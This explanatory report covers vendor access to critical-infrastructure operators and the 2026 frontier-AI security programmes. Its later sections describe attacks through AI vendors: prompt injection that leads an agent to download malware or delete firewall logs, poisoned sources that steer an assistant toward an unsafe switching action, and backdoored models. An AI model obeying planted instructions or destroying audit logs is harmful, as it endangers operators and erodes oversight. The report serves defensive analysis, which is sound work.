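# Frontier AI Developers in Critical-Infrastructure Security: Privileged Access, Attacks Through the Vendor, and Isolation or Emergency Access

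## How do operators of critical infrastructure depend on outside vendors?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, telecoms and payments. Operators, the organisations that run these systems, rarely build or maintain all of their own technology. They buy equipment, software and security services from outside companies, some of which keep access to the operator's computers long after the sale. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now also supply operators with security tools, staff and advice. The reasons for giving vendors access, and the ways it can go wrong, predate the AI companies' programmes, and a small water utility illustrates most of them.

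US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published in August 2024 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists 16 sectors that fall under this definition, including water. In later GAO testimony, also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Hinchman (2026) counted over 153,000 drinking-water systems in the country. Most are small, and about 80 percent of the community systems together serve only about 8 percent of the population.

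### Office computing and operational technology

A water utility draws water from a lake, river or aquifer, filters and disinfects it, stores it in tanks and pumps it to homes and businesses. Its office computers (information technology, or IT) handle work such as customer billing and email. Its operational technology (OT) runs the physical equipment. It measures tank levels and water pressure, turns pumps on and off, and adds chemicals. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, do much of this work. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* compares them to a household thermostat, which takes a reading and switches the heating to match. A central system collects the controllers' readings, displays them to staff and sends their commands back to the controllers.

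*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards agency's handbook, explains why OT and office systems need different care. Staff can usually reboot an office system that malfunctions, and the main consequence is a delay to business. In OT, even momentary downtime may be unacceptable, and staff have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Human safety comes first, then protection of the physical process. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT lasts 10 to 15 and sometimes longer.

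OT software is also so specialised that its vendor usually makes any changes to it. Support usually comes from a single company, so a utility may have no other source of help with a control system it chose fifteen years ago. Some vendors' licences and service agreements rule out other firms' security products, and an operator that installs one without approval can lose the vendor's support.

Utilities once kept OT largely separate from the internet and the office network. GAO found that they have been connecting them for automation and remote control, and that many have not put proper barriers between them. An attacker who gets into the office network can then reach the pumps, a technique called lateral movement. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had entered IT networks in several sectors, including water. The agencies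 had high confidence that the group could cross into OT and disrupt services.

An attack on an operator's office IT systems can stop its physical operations even if the attacker never reaches the systems that control them. In 2021 intruders breached the IT systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, according to *CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber-security guidance for operators.

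### Why operators let vendors in

Small utilities are short of staff. One person may run several water systems spread over a large area, and sector officials told GAO that small and medium-sized utilities generally employ no cybersecurity professionals because they doubt they need them or cannot offer competitive pay. Some rely on plant staff with little or no security training, while others hire outside contractors.

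Operators give vendors remote access partly for maintenance, so that a vendor can diagnose a faulty controller or update the control software without travelling to every site. A contractor can also monitor a network overnight, which a handful of plant staff cannot. Operators rely on vendors for security updates too, because the vendor holds the fix for a weakness that attackers may already know. Installing an update can interrupt service, however, and some water utilities leave security fixes uninstalled to avoid that risk. Outside firms also provide incident response, which is help during or after an attack or failure, using skills that the operator could not justify employing all year.

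Remote connections can expose operators to attack, as happened to US water utilities in the summer of 2026. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps operators defend themselves, said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* quotes the agency on the results, which included boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. In Minnesota, where hackers tried to break into at least 30 municipal systems over two days, utilities shut down the control computers and sent staff to work the equipment by hand. Officials there said the water stayed safe. American University notes that, according to reports so far, the Minnesota attackers reached controllers connected directly to the internet, so they seem not to have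 needed a vendor's access. A utility that removes such connections closes that route but loses the cheapest way to supervise a distant pump.

### Kinds of access, and kinds of attack

Privileged access is permission to see, change or stop things that ordinary users cannot. For example, a contractor who can reprogram a pump controller has it, but a billing clerk who opens customer accounts does not.

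Access also differs in how long it lasts. Standing access is always open, while emergency access is closed until the operator opens it for one incident and a limited time. The usual rule for granting access is least privilege, which means that each person or program should have only the permissions its job requires, and only while the job lasts. Under that rule, a vendor that services the chlorine pumps once a year would not have a permanent login to the whole plant.

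Standing access is convenient, but it can easily remain in place after the need for it has ended. A former employee of a Kansas water district logged in remotely with credentials that nobody had revoked, tampered with the cleaning and disinfecting processes, and later pleaded guilty. The same thing could happen with a contractor's login. GAO counts vendors and contractors as insiders, alongside employees, because they have authorised access, and notes that insiders can do damage unwittingly.

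An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker takes from a first foothold to the real target. At a water utility, it might run from an office computer, across a poorly separated network, to the controllers. A supply-chain attack begins earlier, at a supplier the target trusts. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) defines a software supply-chain attack as one in which the attacker enters a vendor's network and plants malicious code in a product before the vendor sends it to customers. Customers then receive the code in an ordinary delivery, so their defences have no break-in to detect.

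### SolarWinds: a trusted update carries an attacker

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors activity on customers' networks and manages the devices attached to them. US federal agencies used Orion widely. Intruders had entered SolarWinds' own network by January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. In February 2020 they began adding malicious code to a file that went into Orion updates. SolarWinds, unaware of the code, made the updates available to customers from late March to early June. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November and made it public in December. By then the spying had gone unnoticed for almost nine months, according to Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers*, which also reported Russia's denial of any involvement.

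Customers installed the attackers' code because it came from SolarWinds through the normal update channel. The attackers exploited that trust, and the customers exposed were those who kept their software up to date.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 of its roughly 300,000 customers could have received a compromised update, and that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* attributes part of the gap to the many customers who downloaded the update but never installed it, and to others who ran it on networks with no outside connection, where the malicious code could not contact the attackers. Early reports put the number of breached organisations above 250, but the US government later settled on about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

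The attackers' choice of targets explains much of the rest. They wanted intelligence and went after the customers who had it. GAO judged that the same access would have let them carry out far more destructive operations. The figure of 100 therefore seems a poor measure of how well the other customers had defended themselves. Those who ran Orion offline had some protection, but many of the others probably had nothing the attackers wanted.

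On 13 December 2020 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to disconnect and disable the affected software. The order cut off the intruders' route, but it also took away a tool agencies used to monitor their own networks, just when they badly needed it.

### CrowdStrike: a vendor causes mass failure with no attacker

CrowdStrike is a US cybersecurity company whose Falcon product installs a program, called a sensor, on each computer it protects. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a routine update with an error in it, and Windows computers that received it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

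The CrowdStrike outage affected less than one percent of all Windows machines, yet GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) called it potentially one of the largest IT outages in history. It grounded commercial flights and interrupted hospital care. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that it also affected banks, government agencies and public-safety systems, and notes CrowdStrike's statement that it was not a cyberattack. Microsoft attributed the widespread damage to CrowdStrike's customers being large organisations that run many critical services.

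The best measurements of this dependence come from hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) probed hospitals' internet-facing systems at regular intervals from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after it. They detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with data, or 34 percent. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days. Probing from outside cannot show whether staff found a workaround, or prove that CrowdStrike caused each failure. Still, the timing is hard to explain otherwise. On one of the study's two measures, failures averaged six a day before the outage and jumped to 128 on 19 July, the day it happened.

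Customers had trusted CrowdStrike to change its product on their machines without asking each time. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor itself were released in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was of the other kind, small and frequent files that adjust what the sensor looks for. CrowdStrike released these quickly to keep up with new threats, and customers had no comparable control over them. An automated checker should have caught the error, but it had a bug of its own. CrowdStrike relied on that checker, a stress test from March, and the success of earlier updates of the same type.

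Recovery took some organisations days because it could not be done remotely, and someone had to get direct access to each affected computer. Microsoft deployed hundreds of its engineers and experts to help customers, so operators relied partly on one vendor to recover from another's mistake.

CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines, and to let customers choose when and where they install them. An operator that tests every update before installing it is safer from a bad one but gets protection against new attacks later. For OT, Stouffer and colleagues recommend that the vendor and operator both test a change thoroughly, and that the operator then introduce it step by step.

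Both cases had wide reach because thousands of otherwise unconnected organisations relied on the same product. The same could be true of AI. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and run an AI system, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. It warns that a compromise anywhere in that chain could expose many independent operators to the same failure at once.

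### What a vendor can see, change and stop

Any vendor relationship can expose an operator in three ways, and it helps to ask about each separately.

First, a vendor can see information about the operator. For a water utility, this might include its network layout, alarm history, customer records and a list of weaknesses it has not yet fixed. This information doesn't let anyone control a pump, but it helps an attacker who steals it from the vendor decide where to start. The main purpose of the SolarWinds operation was spying.

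A vendor may also be able to change software, settings, user accounts, or the limits on how much chlorine a pump can add. An attacker who controls the vendor's update channel gains the same power, as happened to the Orion customers.

The third is what the vendor can stop, which can be more than its formal permissions suggest. CrowdStrike's customers agreed to let the company adjust a sensor, not shut down their computers, but that access was enough to crash 8.5 million machines. A vendor may be able to stop an operator's work without even having a login, if the operator depends on a service that runs on the vendor's side. Tully and colleagues give the example of Change Healthcare, a company that served a large share of US healthcare organisations. A ransomware attack on it caused disruption on a national scale.

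Each kind of exposure calls for a different precaution. An operator can limit what a vendor sees by sharing less, and limit the harm from changes by testing them and keeping the right to refuse them. To withstand a stoppage, it needs a way to carry on without the vendor, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to run vital systems for three months while cut off from all other networks. An AI developer could hold any combination of the three powers. If its model only reviews a utility's code for flaws, the developer can see the code. If its agents (AI models that use tools and act over many steps with little supervision) also install the fixes, the developer can change the utility's systems too. If the control room comes to depend on the model for its daily work, the developer can stop that work by going offline.

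## What access do AI developers now have to operators and governments?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both moved into infrastructure security in 2026. Each runs a trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders models or capabilities that the company withholds from the public. The companies restrict access because a model that can help a utility find a flaw in a pump controller's software can also help an attacker find it.

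### Anthropic: Project Glasswing and what followed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, lists 11 partners, including Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

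The first partners were mostly technology companies checking their own code. A week after the launch, few infrastructure-security firms seemed to be among them, and some were pressing to join, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, this time including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that many of them are vendors whose code other organisations rely on. The company estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*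 (2026).

A utility that doesn't take part in Glasswing can still benefit from it when the maker of its software fixes a flaw and sends out an update.

On 6 October Anthropic folded Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the ordinary versions of Claude as blocking most cyber work. The new programme relaxes those blocks in three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out the vetting for each:

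- Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and checking vulnerabilities. Organisations and individuals can apply. Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity or business and aims to answer within two days. It considers this tier suitable for most infrastructure operators.
- Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users. They need background checks and evidence of a security programme or of earlier testing work.
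- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for the models they already use.

Applicants attest to most of their security controls themselves. Anthropic's software enforces a few, such as a seven-day limit on the keys that programs use to call the model, but the guide mentions no inspection of an applicant's network.

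The access tiers differ greatly in what they allow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber challenges, with five attempts at each. Without programme access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. Approval for Red Team Access is therefore as valuable to an attacker as to a defender.

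Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders would find it hard to check that multiple, because the partners with the most to report may also have been the most likely to answer.

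Anthropic also provides staff support through a programme it began in June for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $15 million in credits. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* puts the limit for a smaller government at $100,000. Participants get hands-on support and weekly training from Anthropic's applied AI team, and California and Texas were among the first to join, according to SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments*. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that by October the company had offered models and technical support to more than half the states, and to large infrastructure operators for work that included incident response.

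The newest programme, and the one closest to physical infrastructure, is the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October. It provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to firms that protect operational technology. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers. The 11 founding partners include CrowdStrike, the industrial-security firms Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. They will use the models to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, noted that Anthropic had not specified who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how partners would test fixes without disrupting a utility. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes Anthropic as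 conceding that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

### OpenAI: Daybreak

OpenAI chose to give more organisations access sooner. Its April plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argued against confining strong cyber models to very few approved partners, since attackers would use whatever tools they could get. It acknowledged that many small hospitals and water utilities could not run such models themselves, and proposed reaching them through intermediaries such as security vendors and sector organisations.

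OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive work. Daybreak Red, for organisations only, adds specialised cyber models for tasks such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). By 3 September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organisation can have several workspaces, so the number of organisations may be lower.

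OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak tools a week after it and more than 150 other organisations publicly called for collective action. The priorities include water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments and community banks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use up within six months. The offer therefore probably costs OpenAI well below $1 billion. It began in the United States, and later in September OpenAI gave Ukraine access to help protect its infrastructure, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure*.

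The announcement also extends OpenAI's reach beyond its direct customers through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) and through the Daybreak Defense Network. MS-ISAC supplies threat warnings and incident response to thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-sector defenders Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the group. Members of the Daybreak Defense Network announced more than 35 products and services that use OpenAI's cyber models.

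A company applies to join Daybreak by filling in a form. The identity-verification firm Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then conducts its own review. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that the controls stay off after approval until the customer's administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI's overview of the programme says that the company considers factors including identity, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly, and that a purchase does not guarantee access. Anthropic's guide is more specific about the evidence an applicant needs, so an outsider can more easily judge how demanding Anthropic's vetting is.

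### Forms of access

Readers can tell little from a programme's name about what the developer can reach. One utility might send Claude a file of code to check, while another might use a maintenance contractor whose software calls Claude in the background. The table shows what the vendor can see, change and stop in six arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the AI developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop | What public documents leave open |
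|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model called over the internet | Whatever the operator sends, such as code or logs | Nothing directly; staff decide whether to act on the answers | The service, by narrowing or withdrawing access | How many operators use it, and for which systems |
| Agent holding the operator's credentials | Whatever the agent reads and sends back to the model | Through the agent, anything the credentials allow | Work that depends on the agent, and any system the agent has permission to shut down | Whether any operator lets an agent act on live OT |
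| Model inside a security firm's product | Whatever the product passes to the model | Whatever the product lets the model's output alter | The AI features, for all of the firm's customers at once | Which customer data reaches the developer, and what still works without the model |
| Model hosted in the customer's own network | Little, unless the customer sends data out | New versions, if the customer installs them | Future updates; the installed copy may keep running | Whether either programme offers this to operators |
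| Engineers on site or connected remotely | Whatever the operator shows them or their accounts open | Whatever their accounts allow | Their own help, and possibly more if they hold administrator rights | What accounts they get, who supervises them and when access ends |
| Shared knowledge of unfixed flaws | Weak points in software that operators run | Nothing directly | Nothing directly, though it can delay a warning | Who inside the company can read the list, and how long it keeps the details |

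The entries describe technical possibilities, and contracts may forbid some of them. They also assume that the developer's own systems are secure.

Both companies may keep what an operator sends to a model over the internet, even though this first arrangement looks the least intrusive. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can watch for misuse, and by default its staff can review requests that automated checks flag. Organisations that already have an exemption can use the programme without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not include zero retention, which OpenAI handles as a separate request. A utility's retained data could include the code of an old control system and a description of its weaknesses.

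Both companies can also cut the service off. Anthropic's terms allow it to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's April plan lists smaller quotas, lower tiers and complete removal as possible responses to abuse or rising risk. Access can also stop for administrative reasons. Under Anthropic's rules, a customer that exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access through Anthropic's developer Console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Each administrator counts as a user. A utility that only uses the model to review code can wait a day, but one that relies on it for overnight monitoring would find the interruption harder to manage.

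The operator decides how much access to give an agent. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* lists tools for running commands, editing files, operating a computer and connecting to other services. An agent that can only read a copy of the utility's code can do little harm, but one with an administrator's login to the control network can do most of what the administrator can. The vendor's model then decides how to use the operator's login. OpenAI advises customers to begin with narrow tasks and to keep people involved in high-impact findings and fixes. Its account of helping water utilities after the summer's attacks describes reviewing code and settings and developing patches, but not agents running plant equipment.

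Small utilities seem most likely to use frontier AI through another company's product or service. Under OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, a security firm can build the model into a product, or its own staff can use the model and give customers the results. OpenAI's deployment engineers help build and test these offerings. Anthropic's similar program requires separate approval for each product or service and does not yet allow products in which customers prompt the model themselves. In August, Anthropic also opened the cyber capabilities of its Mythos 5 model to defenders through partners' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

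These rules keep powerful models away from unvetted users. They also put a company between the operator and the AI developer, and the operator may have no contract with the developer. CrowdStrike is a partner in both of Anthropic's infrastructure efforts, and its sensor already runs on millions of machines. The announcements do not specify what the partners' products send back to the AI developers, or whether a partner must tell customers which model it uses, so an operator would have to ask.

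Hosting a model in the customer's own network would remove much of this dependence, but neither company's published terms offer this to operators. Customers reach Anthropic's programme through its own service, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's clouds, or through approved third-party platforms. The cloud providers' computers are also outside the plant. Operators can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, on their own computers, though it may be less capable. Governments that use AI on classified networks have come closer to hosting a developer's best models themselves.

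Public documents give the least detail about what access the developers' engineers have. Anthropic's "on-site" engineers go to the firms that defend operational technology, but the launch announcement does not make clear whether they will also enter the plants of those firms' customers. In the programmes for states and for MS-ISAC members, "hands-on" help could mean anything from a video call to a login. An engineer with a remote account on the control network has a great deal of privileged access, while one who only watches a colleague work has none. An operator's contract or access log would show what access an engineer has, but neither is normally public.

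Unlike the other arrangements, a developer's knowledge of unfixed flaws can involve risk to an operator that is not its customer. In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had confirmed 827 serious vulnerabilities that it had not yet disclosed to the people who maintain the software. It had disclosed another 530, of which maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic explained that it had probably missed some patches, that most of the disclosures were recent, and that maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. These figures concern open-source code, which anyone may reuse, so a utility's control software can contain the same flaws without the utility knowing.

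Glasswing partners also share results. Dragos has said it will contribute findings to Anthropic's aggregated reporting, which may well leave out the details an attacker would need. In its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form, OpenAI asks applicants not to submit vulnerabilities or confidential information.

### Why the role grew

The most direct reason for this access is that Anthropic and OpenAI had something defenders wanted and could not get elsewhere. Once Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it had to decide who could use the model. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). By early June Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. At the launch, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the ideal home for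 such work, but both companies still decide for themselves whom to admit.

Governments have other links to developers. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on ways to measure and reduce nuclear risks from AI, and it is a private-sector collaborator in the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. These partnerships build trust and personal contacts, which presumably make officials more likely to call an AI company about a threat to the power grid.

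CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would normally have taken a leading role in working out how a model like Mythos Preview could help infrastructure operators, but cuts at the agency left more of that work to private companies. By April 2026 the Trump administration had cut CISA's funding, staff and resources and proposed further cuts, according to Axios, which gave no figures. The Senate had not confirmed the nominee to lead the agency after more than a year. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic after designating the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on security grounds. Several people Axios approached would not discuss the model because of that case.

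There is some evidence at state level that AI companies have filled part of the gap CISA left. Anthropic presented its $15 million programme as a way to close funding gaps, which SC Media linked to changes in federal programmes. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, argued that the agency could still play a critical coordinating role. With more staff, it might have set priorities among utilities, tested the companies' offers and advised operators on what access to grant.

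But the cuts to CISA cannot be the whole explanation. The companies also expanded in Ukraine and in Europe, where CISA was never the national defender, and a fully funded CISA would still have needed Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview. The US government did not withdraw completely either, since it helps review applicants for Anthropic's highest tier. The companies also had commercial reasons to expand, because credits introduce customers to a product they may later pay for. The cuts seem to explain why operators had so little independent advice when the companies arrived better than they explain why the companies came.

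Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many operators need more workers who understand how to protect physical systems. Access to models does not fix that shortage, and AI companies are poorly placed to fill it. If customers use OpenAI's subsidized credits on schedule, the credits will run out around March 2027, and the September announcement did not set out what utilities would pay afterwards. A water utility that relies on Daybreak in its daily work by then will have to find the money or go back to its previous staff and methods.

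## How could an attack reach an operator through its AI vendor?

An attacker who cannot break into a water utility directly may still be able to use something the utility trusts, such as a vendor's engineer, a stored credential, a software update or a document its AI agent reads. Each route depends on a chain of trust relationships, and a control at any link can stop the attack.

### The vendor's staff accounts

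An attacker who takes over a vendor engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can, and the vendor's systems may not be able to tell the two apart. Requiring a physical security key to sign in, as OpenAI does for individuals who join Daybreak, blocks many takeover attempts because a stolen password is no longer enough.

The attacker then needs the account to have access to the utility's data, such as code and logs the utility sent to the model, which the vendor may keep to check for misuse. The vendor can stop the attack at this step by letting an engineer open only one customer's records, for one case, with a colleague's approval. The utility can limit the loss by removing passwords and network addresses from logs before sending them.

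The most dangerous version of the attack continues into the utility's own network through a remote account that a vendor engineer received during a past incident. The utility is then trusting the vendor to know who is using the account. Emergency access blocks this route because it leaves no old account for the attacker to use and lets plant staff watch the session. A dishonest engineer would pass every sign-in check, so approval from a second person and logs that the engineer cannot edit matter more against insiders.

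### The tokens that connect its product

Many AI products connect to customers' systems through tokens, strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password. A utility might issue one so that the vendor's product can read its maintenance tickets. The ticket system then accepts requests from anyone who holds the token. If the vendor stores all its customers' tokens in one place, an intruder who copies them can access each customer's system directly, without deceiving anyone.

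The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that attackers can steal tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow gains all that access and can approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

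To prevent this, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and systems to refuse any agent missing from a central register. Systems should check permission at every action, since an attacker can exploit an approval given once at start-up. Both ends of a connection should also prove their identity with certificates, so a copied token would be useless without the matching key.

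Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys mainly protects Claude from unauthorized use, because customers' programs use those keys to call the model. The limit doesn't cover the token that gives access to a utility's ticket system. The utility issues that token and has to set the expiry date itself. To cut off a breached vendor, it also needs a list of every token it has issued, which a small utility with no security staff may well not have.

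### Its updates and model files

An attacker can exploit an operator's trust in the software its vendor delivers. Vendors usually protect that software with a digital signature, which shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature lets the utility detect a file that an outsider swapped in transit, but not one that an attacker altered before the vendor signed it, as happened with SolarWinds's Orion software. To guard against that, the vendor has to control who can change the software while it is being built, and the utility has to test what arrives and install it in stages.

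AI products make updates harder for a utility to control. When a utility calls a model over the internet, the vendor can replace the model without the utility installing anything, and the utility cannot test or postpone the change unless the vendor offers versions that stay the same.

A model that runs on the utility's own computers arrives as a file of parameters, often billions of numbers, that nobody can review line by line like code. Thapa and colleagues list persistent backdoors among the possible consequences of a compromised AI supply chain. A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances the attacker has chosen, so ordinary testing could easily miss it. A utility that keeps the previous version can go back to it, but only once someone notices a problem. Limiting what the model's output can change protects the plant until then.

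### Hostile content that the operator's agent reads

An agent reads emails, manuals and web pages to do its work, and language models do not reliably distinguish information in a document from instructions in it. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, without having to enter the vendor's systems. If the agent follows them, the utility's systems accept the action because the agent is authorized to access them.

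The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. They expect filters and input checks to solve the problem only partly. In another example, an agent that installs patches has write access to every file. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. It could not have done so without write access to them, however innocent the request sounded. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that adjusts chlorine doses.

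An agent can also do harm when it only gives advice. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker alters one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An employee short of time and information accepts the recommendation, and other tools reuse the wrong data. Human approval is a weak control here because the person approving the action relies on much the same corrupted information as the assistant. Approval works better when staff check something the assistant's sources cannot affect, such as a gauge at the substation.

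### The vendor's own suppliers

The AI vendor also trusts outside parties, including the cloud providers that run its models, the developers of open-source code in its products, and contractors who work alongside its staff. An attacker who compromises one of them may be able to reach the vendor's accounts, tokens or updates. The utility may not know the supplier exists, especially if it bought its AI through a security firm.

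Agents can also add suppliers while they work, because some load tools and software packages as they need them. An attacker can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to that of a legitimate one, and an agent may pick it. The agencies note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a product. A utility can use the inventory to check quickly whether it is affected once someone else discovers a malicious component, but the inventory will not reveal that a component is malicious.

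A small utility cannot audit its vendor's cloud provider, but it can limit what the vendor's product has access to. If the product can only read a copy of the utility's maintenance records, an attacker who gets in through it can read those records but cannot control the pumps, whichever supplier the attack began with.

### Stores of unfixed flaws

AI developers also hold a large collection of flaws in other people's software, on a scale that few other vendors match. Software maintainers trust whoever finds a flaw to keep the details private until a fix is ready. An attacker who copied the collection could directly attack the operators that run the software. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, called the collection "a big target" for states and other attackers in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026), two days after Project Glasswing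 began.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Partners were mostly checking their own software, so details of the flaws are probably spread across many companies' systems. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix.

On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws that the company had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, many without an outside review.

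Sources disagree on how many of the flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 entries marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the same count included another 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers and 193 not yet reported. Anthropic reports 629 patched flaws. KIberblick says this larger number includes every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they answered the report, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The larger number seems to be the better estimate of how many fixes exist, but it still leaves nearly 4,500 reported flaws with no known patch.

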